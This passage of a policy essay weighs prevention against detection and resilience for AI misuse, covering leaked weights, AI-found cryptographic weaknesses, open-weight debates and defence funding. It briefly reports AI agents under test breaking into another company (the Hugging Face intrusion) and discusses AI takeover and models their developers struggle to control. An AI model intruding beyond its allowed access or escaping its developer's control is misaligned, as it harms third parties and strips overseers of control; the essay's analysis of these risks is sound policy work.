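The value of detection also has two parts: the chance of noticing the misuse and the share of the harm that somebody can still avoid at that point. Multiplying them gives the expected share of harm that detection prevents. The figures below are invented.

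| Example | Chance of noticing | Harm still avoidable | Expected share of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder in a well-monitored network | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| The same intruder, when nobody reads the alert until Monday | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Outbreak in a country with good surveillance and no stockpile | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Abuse images that their maker keeps at home | 2% | 50% | 1% |

Extra money usually does the most good where the figure is lowest. In the outbreak example, perfect surveillance would raise the share of harm avoided from 9% to 10%. Equipment that made 30% of the harm avoidable would raise that share to 27%. OpenAI had a similar imbalance in the summer of 2026, when its tools raised alerts but staff let the tests continue. The company later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

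Suppose a leaked tool would do $100 million of harm. Its owner could spend $1 million on takedown notices that keep the tool from most criminals for two more weeks. If defenders are removing 1% of the harm each week, the delay is worth $2 million. For the same money, potential victims could raise their chance of noticing an attack from 30% to 40%. If half the harm is still avoidable when they notice, this is worth $5 million, so the money should move to detection.

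But if defenders were removing 5% of the harm each week, the takedowns would be worth $10 million and the money should stay there. Quick defenders strengthen the case for prevention because they can remove more harm in two extra weeks.

### When nobody can see the misuse

Encryption is an extreme case in which detection helps very little. Someone who has recorded a bank's encrypted traffic can try to decrypt it on his own computer, and nothing in the bank's logs will change if he succeeds. The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The chance of noticing the decryption is close to zero, and so is the share of harm still avoidable, because nobody can get the recordings back. The main remaining defence is to replace the encryption before anyone records more.

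This became urgent after researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

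The NSA and two other American agencies had already said that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of the discovery through classified channels, confirmed that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

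The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Neither they nor the government has named the algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) adds that they haven't said whether the findings weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the encryption or break it completely.

The NSA advised replacing old encryption faster. It told owners of the government's most sensitive systems to list everything that depends on encryption, require post-quantum methods in new purchases and plan to replace equipment they can't update. It gave priority to the signatures that devices use to check that their built-in software is genuine, because these may be impossible to change after purchase. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance allows larger versions of established methods,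 such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move.

Secrecy gives organizations time to replace their encryption, but only until somebody else makes the same discovery, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. If the secret lasted as long after the announcement as Mythos Preview's head start in building exploits, it would end around the end of April 2027. The two companies aim to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. A June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. In a few months of secrecy, the companies could complete much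 of their work, but federal agencies could complete very little of theirs.

The companies' reluctance to name the algorithms also has a downside. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the public and security experts have to rely on "breadcrumbs" that may be wrong, while the people who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. CyberScoop describes increasingly dire online speculation that the main encryption methods had failed.

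Withholding the names of weak algorithms probably does less damage than withholding details of an ordinary software flaw, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. But an organisation with a hundred systems to convert can't tell which to start with. The NSA could privately warn the maker of a flawed product, as it did with Microsoft, but it can't privately warn everyone who uses a common encryption method.

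Anthropic has published other cryptographic findings when the immediate risk was low. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, which the NSA still recommends. Anthropic said these weaknesses had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics the algorithms rely on.

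The recommended replacement is therefore the best one available, but it is not guaranteed to last. The NSA also advises organisations to buy systems with enough memory and processing power to change algorithms again. Because the replacement may not last, this less prominent advice may prove among the most valuable.

Detection still has a small role. An attacker who forges the signature on a software update has to deliver the update to a victim, which leaves a file that somebody can examine, whereas a spy who reads old recordings leaves no trace.

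### Weeds, mussels and irreversible payments

Biologists and economists have compared the cost of keeping invasive species out with the cost of controlling them afterwards. In *An Ounce of Prevention or a Pound of Cure* (2002), Brian Leung and colleagues calculated that keeping zebra mussels out of a single American lake with a power plant could be worth up to $324,000 a year. By comparison, the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 in 2001 on managing all aquatic invaders in all the country's lakes.

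After an invasive species reaches one lake, the next lake is still worth protecting, and so is the successor to a leaked AI model. But the species has to invade each lake separately, whereas one upload can make a model available everywhere.

Research on weeds shows that the chance of recalling something can depend on how far it has spread. In a 2002 study of Californian eradication projects, Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn found that removal usually succeeded when an infestation covered less than a hectare, but in only about a quarter of cases between 100 and 1,000 hectares. A developer might similarly recover a file from three known researchers, though not from a public torrent. Even with three researchers, success would be harder to confirm than with weeds, because a copy of a file is easier to hide.

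Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a stronger argument for prevention in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model prevention as a stock that lasts and detection as a flow that loses value as attackers improve. For example, if a bank removes an AI agent's ability to make irreversible payments, that protection works against every later attacker, while a fraud detector has to keep improving as attackers do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection can't replace prevention when the harm is irreversible.

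Part of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption that nobody can intercept the irreversible action through review. The paper is also preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative. Its idea of prevention doesn't fit leaked weights, because the protection provided by secrecy can disappear in an afternoon. Lasting changes are mostly made to the target, such as replacing weak encryption or Mozilla's redesign of Firefox, and are better described as resilience. The paper is a useful warning against moving the whole prevention budget into monitoring, because some of that money could pay for repairs that don't need repeating every time attackers improve.

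### When better detectors lose

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give an example in which more detection hardly helps. They score a state's ability to hide a nuclear weapons programme and inspectors' ability to find one, and the chance of catching a secret programme depends on the gap between the two scores. The inspectors start ahead, 50 to 20, but AI and other technologies raise the score for hiding, to at most 120.

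With ordinary improvements, the inspectors' score rises to 59 over the decade. An ambitious programme of three early upgrades raises it to 82. The table gives the number of undetected attempts to build a weapon expected over ten years, assuming a 5% chance of an attempt each year.

| Time for the technology that helps states hide to double | Ordinary detectors | Better detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.003 |
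| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In the fastest case, states overtake the ordinary detectors after about 13 months and the better ones after about 17, so the extra money gains only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that, in that case, export controls, limits on model weights or efforts to reduce states' desire for a bomb would be more worthwhile than better detectors.

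This conclusion is plausible, but none of the six scenarios includes export controls, so the model doesn't show how much they would achieve. The result also depends on a ceiling for hiding that is well above the best score the detectors can reach. The almost complete success in the slowest case is fragile too, because on the same assumptions states would overtake the better detectors about four months after the ten-year period ends.

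Their more useful finding is that when the technology for hiding improves quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. In their model, states are also more likely to make an attempt once they have a large lead over the inspectors. With this effect included, the better detectors cut the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest case from 1.44 to 0.90, which is a worthwhile reduction but still leaves a very high risk.

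Nuclear weapons still require uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and easier to track than knowledge. Misusing a language model often requires no comparable material. The nuclear case therefore supports keeping prevention where a physical chokepoint remains, as with synthetic DNA, but gives much less support to guarding a model file that thousands of people already have.

### Signs that it is time to shift

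A developer or government can decide in advance what evidence would make it move money away from guarding a particular capability. Four signs would be especially informative:

1. Anyone can download a model that matches the restricted one at the dangerous skill. A general ranking can miss this, as the case of GLM-5.3 suggests.

2. Takedowns no longer make the thing harder to get. If an investigator can find a working copy in ten minutes both before and after a round of notices, the notices are buying no time.

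3. A small group could afford to rebuild the capability. Training costs fall fast enough that planners should check this every few months.

4. Defenders have stopped making use of the delay. If the queue of reported but unfixed flaws keeps growing, money for repairs will probably do more good than another month of restriction.

These are signs that it may be time to cut prevention, but detection and response have to start growing much earlier, because hiring staff, installing monitoring and practising all take time. A sensible time to start is when the capability first appears in a leading model. This means paying for both kinds of work for a while, which is expensive, but an organisation that waits for a copy to appear online will have nothing ready.

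The warning that more than 100 companies issued on 27 August 2026 came late. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the others said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and called for collective action in the "limited window" that remained. They published the letter about a day before Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was due to end. Much of the time to prepare for attacks that depend on building exploits had already passed. Organisations would have had more than four extra months if they had started preparing when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

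### Giving up too early or too late

The NSA kept the EternalBlue flaw secret for too long, waiting months after it had reason to fear a theft. Meta made a much less serious version of the same mistake when it sent a notice about llama-dl 17 days after the leak. People who are good at guarding something may keep guarding it because that is their job, and dividing a budget among existing teams will tend to keep them doing the same work.

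Giving up on prevention too early can look more sensible at the time than continuing it. A government might stop screening DNA orders because the influenza papers are in print, even though a reader still needs to obtain the DNA. In *Take a Risk* (2007), a study of invasive species, David Finnoff and colleagues argued that cautious managers can favour control over prevention because prevention only lowers the chance of an invasion, while the results of control are more certain.

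As a rough example, suppose guarding a model costs $1 million a month, and stopping while the model is still contained would add $20 million of harm. Guarding is then worth the money if the chance that the model is still contained exceeds 5%. When guarding is cheap and the possible harm is great, it makes sense to continue well after containment has probably failed. The threshold is higher if the same money could prevent more than $1 million of harm in another way. If it could pay for patches that would prevent $5 million of harm, for example, the chance of continued containment would have to exceed 25%.

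The threshold should also depend on whether the decision is reversible. A company that stops sending takedown notices can start again next month, but if it publishes the weights of its next model because the last set leaked, it can't take them back.

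## The dispute over restricting access or building resilience

Almost everyone in the policy argument over dangerous AI wants both prevention and preparation. They disagree about how much time restrictions can gain, whether governments will do anything useful with that time, and what drawbacks the restrictions have.

### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for keeping weapons from those who don't already have them. They fear that a capable model could help a small group start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. The threat of retaliation may deter a government but not a terrorist group. They also think AI often favours attackers, because cures take longer to develop than viruses take to spread, and critical infrastructure operators are slow to install fixes.

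Their plan has three pillars:

1. Chip security. Governments track advanced AI chips and restrict who can get them.

2. Information security. Developers guard the weights of dangerous models against theft.

3. Safeguards. Developers make their models less likely to help with an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan is more limited than its critics sometimes suggest. They want security that would stop terrorists but not necessarily a superpower, and they don't ask for a licensing system. They would rule out publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills, because nobody could withdraw the weights afterwards.

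Nobody has managed to recall published weights, and WannaCry hit hospitals that hadn't installed an available fix. Both facts support restricting access. But guarding one company's weights doesn't stop another company from building an equally capable model, as Z.ai nearly did with GLM-5.3. Restricting access therefore requires every capable developer to keep dangerous models closed, including developers in rival countries. Rival governments might agree to this for pandemic weapons, which threaten all of them. For hacking, Z.ai offered at most a two-week delay.

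### Toner's case for short delays

Toner wrote her essay partly as a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts that terrorists might use AI to kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks that trying to deny them a fixed capability forever would fail. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective. She thinks AI is similar because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

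She would still keep new capabilities private for a while and use the delay to prepare. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two, and that they talk about terrorists because their main worry, AI escaping human control, sounds less respectable. If so, part of the disagreement is about wording, though she thinks Hendrycks and colleagues do mean to deny access indefinitely.

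Project Glasswing came close to a trial of her approach, and the delay helped Mozilla far more than it helped short-staffed volunteer maintainers.

One of Toner's two exceptions is the case where AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval. In that case, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". The year 2026 already looked a little like this. Between April and December, defenders had to deal with models that build exploits, agents that broke into another company, and weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

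Her other exception is AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. She thinks chip export controls could help here by limiting who can build the largest clusters, although they would not stop someone with eight chips in a basement. The Hugging Face intrusion supports treating this risk separately. OpenAI could halt its agents because it ran them itself, but nobody could halt every copy of a published model. Good defences against criminals are therefore not enough to make it safe to publish a model that its own developer struggles to control.

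### Restrictions that grow

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unforeseen dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

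Critics of nonproliferation object that it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. They also expect restrictions to escalate. A government that found a capability spreading anyway might restrict open weights, then paid access to closed models, and then the movement of researchers.

Their historical examples only partly support their argument, because they show governments overreaching but also show that restrictions can be scaled back. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released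 some. Courts and later officials rolled those restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Schneier describes a newer example in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable, a constrained version of Mythos. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, including American defenders. The shutdown was evidently short, since Hugging Face's investigators tried Fable in July.

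Schneier thinks the order was pointless because others were already getting similar results from cheaper models with a better harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. Chip controls and well-guarded weights do little to prevent this. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes another way to get more from a model, which is to combine it with sensitive biological data, and recommends resilience for risks that other rules miss.

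Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions. They call chip export controls a modest measure and think testing before release could give defenders time. They also support screening DNA orders, which is a chokepoint. Their objection to brittle defences is a convincing reason not to rely on a single chokepoint, but it doesn't justify abandoning one that still works.

### Amodei and the open-weights letter

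Kimi K3 turned the dispute into a public row in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI joined them over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

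In Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that dependence on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Fable's shutdown supports the last argument, since a security team that runs its own model can keep using it whatever happens to a provider.

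Amodei replied on 27 July, on Anthropic's website, that his company had never asked for a ban. He considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing to stop criminals. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI, which it might never release, and his second is misuse by criminals and terrorists. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders, especially in biology.

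Both sides have money at stake. Axios reported that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they aren't enough reason to dismiss them.

Testing is the least divisive of Amodei's proposals, but a test protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. Z.ai recognised the danger of GLM-5.3 and published its weights anyway. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks such testing may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

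### How long can a restriction last?

In April 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who opposes banning open models, welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a closed model's abilities. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he also expected cost to limit misuse. He roughly estimated that running a model on the scale of Mythos would take about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day.

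Both assumptions now look too optimistic for hacking. The delay for exploits was under five months, and the working Firefox exploits Epoch AI got from GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000 each, which a serious criminal could afford.

Amodei would reply that this tested controls that Chinese companies were still evading, through smuggling and other workarounds. He also thinks distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. He may be right, but it is unclear how much closing the chip loopholes or preventing distillation would have delayed GLM-5.3, whose improvement over GLM-5.2 came largely from extra training on practice tasks.

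Better enforcement would allow a fairer test of restriction. If open models then took a year or more to match closed ones at the same dangerous skill, and this held across several releases, the case for restriction would be much stronger. If the gap stayed at around five months, more enforcement would be hard to justify as a defence against misuse, though it might still serve Amodei's aim of limiting China's military power. A single late release would be weak evidence that enforcement works, because a company can also choose to hold back its weights.

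### Do defenders gain more from wide access?

The letter claims both that defenders gain from capable AI and that they gain from everyone having it. The first claim has much better evidence. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes asking ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. As OpenAI's president, Brockman has a stake in the result, and a simple website is an easy case, but Mozilla's results with Firefox also support the claim. However, both used closed models, so neither example shows that defenders needed open weights.

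Hugging Face's investigation in July is better evidence for openness because it relied on an open model after closed ones refused to help. However, vetted access might have solved part of that problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers as an older precedent. These programs feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and they have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download one, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a skilled person usually still has to turn the flaw a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas the new models can do that step too.

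Defenders probably gain more than attackers where a well-staffed team owns the code and can update users within days. Attackers probably gain more where updates take months, as in many hospitals. With image models, open weights clearly benefited abusers and gave the hotlines little help.

Amodei wants pre-release tests to answer this question. These tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a water company installs a fix. Researchers would also need to follow organisations after a major open release and compare the flaws they closed using the model with the break-ins it made possible. Those break-ins will be hard to count, since investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

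### Can governments deliver resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments are bad at the kind of work that resilience, their preferred policy, requires. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to a few AI companies may need only a president's signature. They think this difference helps explain why restriction is so tempting.

Recent American budget proposals support their diagnosis. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the president's 2027 request would cut $386 million and 867 jobs, nearly a quarter of the total, from the cybersecurity agency CISA. The same administration proposed cutting federal sewage monitoring by four-fifths. Congress has often softened such requests, so the CISA cut may be smaller, according to eSecurity Planet's *2027 POTUS Budget Proposal Targets CISA With Funding Cuts*.

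Governments can do this work when they pay for it. In testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), Tennessee reported receiving about $21 million over four rounds of federal grants and securing 89,684 local government devices. That is at most about $234 per device, since the money also paid for training. The state could have used several times as much. Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee asked Congress to renew the programme (White, *US states urge Congress to renew cybersecurity grants*).

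Unannounced inspections of the same organisations before and after resilience spending would be a better check than counting protected devices, because the count doesn't show how many attacks the devices withstood. NHS Digital's inspections before WannaCry, which all 88 trusts inspected failed, provide the kind of baseline this needs. If results barely improved after several years of adequate funding, the case for relying on resilience would be much weaker.

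Nonproliferation also needs competent government, however. A state that can't keep enough cybersecurity advisers may struggle to track chips around the world.

### Who pays

Much of the new money comes from AI companies and the foundation attached to one of them.

| Source | Commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million in grants, nearly final when announced | AI resilience |
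| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion over a year | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, over an unspecified period | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $1 billion, mostly for use within six months | Subsidised models, training and support for cyber defenders |
| Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Free use of its model in Project Glasswing |
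| British government | Up to £4 million | Seed grants for protecting societal systems |

The larger funding figures are easy to misread as money for AI resilience alone. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported the foundation's one-year pledge in March, but AI resilience is only one of the four causes it covers. The most relevant figure is the $130 million reported in Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, though even that is divided among biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

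OpenAI's separate billion, announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), goes to water companies, local governments, small banks, open-source maintainers and others with few security staff. Much of it is discounted use of OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI sets their price, so the headline figure may be well above what the help costs to provide. Models can find flaws and draft fixes, but a small water company still needs someone to install them without interrupting the supply. OpenAI acknowledges this and is adding training through MS-ISAC, a centre that shares threat warnings among American state and local bodies. MS-ISAC lost federal money in 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *CISA says its not abandoning the states. Cyber officials aren’t so sure* (2025).

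A six-month subsidy is too short to sustain a permanent service, though it can clear a backlog. It also leaves public bodies relying on a company whose products add to the threat. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a statement from multiple companies, asked governments on 27 August to fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, but it named no sum.

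*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that commercial distributors of open models should be legally responsible for a proportionate share of foreseeable harm. This would give them a reason to test models and buy insurance. Liability would do little about an anonymous uploader, or about a foreign company with no assets a court could seize.

### Poorer countries

Published weights reach every country on the same day, while defences reach some countries later than others. A developer can't apply the preparedness test in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* one country at a time, because it can't restrict published weights to well-prepared countries.

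Some defences are easy to share across countries. A Firefox user in Malawi can install the same fixes as one in California, and a DNA supplier anywhere can use shared screening software. Other defences depend on local hospitals, electricity engineers and investigators. Bernardi and colleagues warned that adaptation depends on institutions with enough skill and money, which many countries lack.

The cost would be large compared with the grants available. Tennessee has about seven million people, so its federal money came to roughly $3 per person. At that rate, a country of 50 million would need about $150 million, more than the roughly $130 million in the OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants. This is only a guide to scale, because wages and the number of computers differ between countries. OpenAI's subsidised access also starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow.

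Restrictions also have drawbacks for these countries. The Fable order targeted foreigners, and a local company that can't afford a leading closed model may depend on open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access pushes risky use to places where it is harder to see. It proposes putting controls into chips instead, with funded programmes and regional authorities to help poorer countries use them. Such chips might reassure exporters, but these countries would still need separate funding for protections such as hospital backup systems.

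The best deal for poorer countries is probably a short delay during which richer governments and companies pay for defences abroad as well as at home. If they pay only for defences at home, the delay mainly benefits the people who were already safest.

### Does giving way once weaken the next restriction?

Supporters of restriction may fear that accepting the spread of hacking models would make it harder to object to something worse. Özcan and colleagues reply that preparing for misuse "is not a concession to failure" and should reinforce controls rather than replace them.

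Companies' behaviour mostly supports this reply, since Meta and Stability AI both became more careful with later models after earlier ones spread. Commercial motives may have played a part, so this is weak evidence about anyone's resolve.

Drift is still a danger, because each developer can say that its model adds only a little to what people can already download. A rule written in advance would help if it named a particular skill, a test for it and the result that would stop publication. Even some opponents of broad bans might accept such a rule. Lambert allows that cyber abuse could become a red line for open models, and the virologist line drawn by Hendrycks and colleagues is narrow enough to leave nearly all open models unrestricted. The main test of such a rule will be whether a company withholds an open model that is ready for release but crosses the line.
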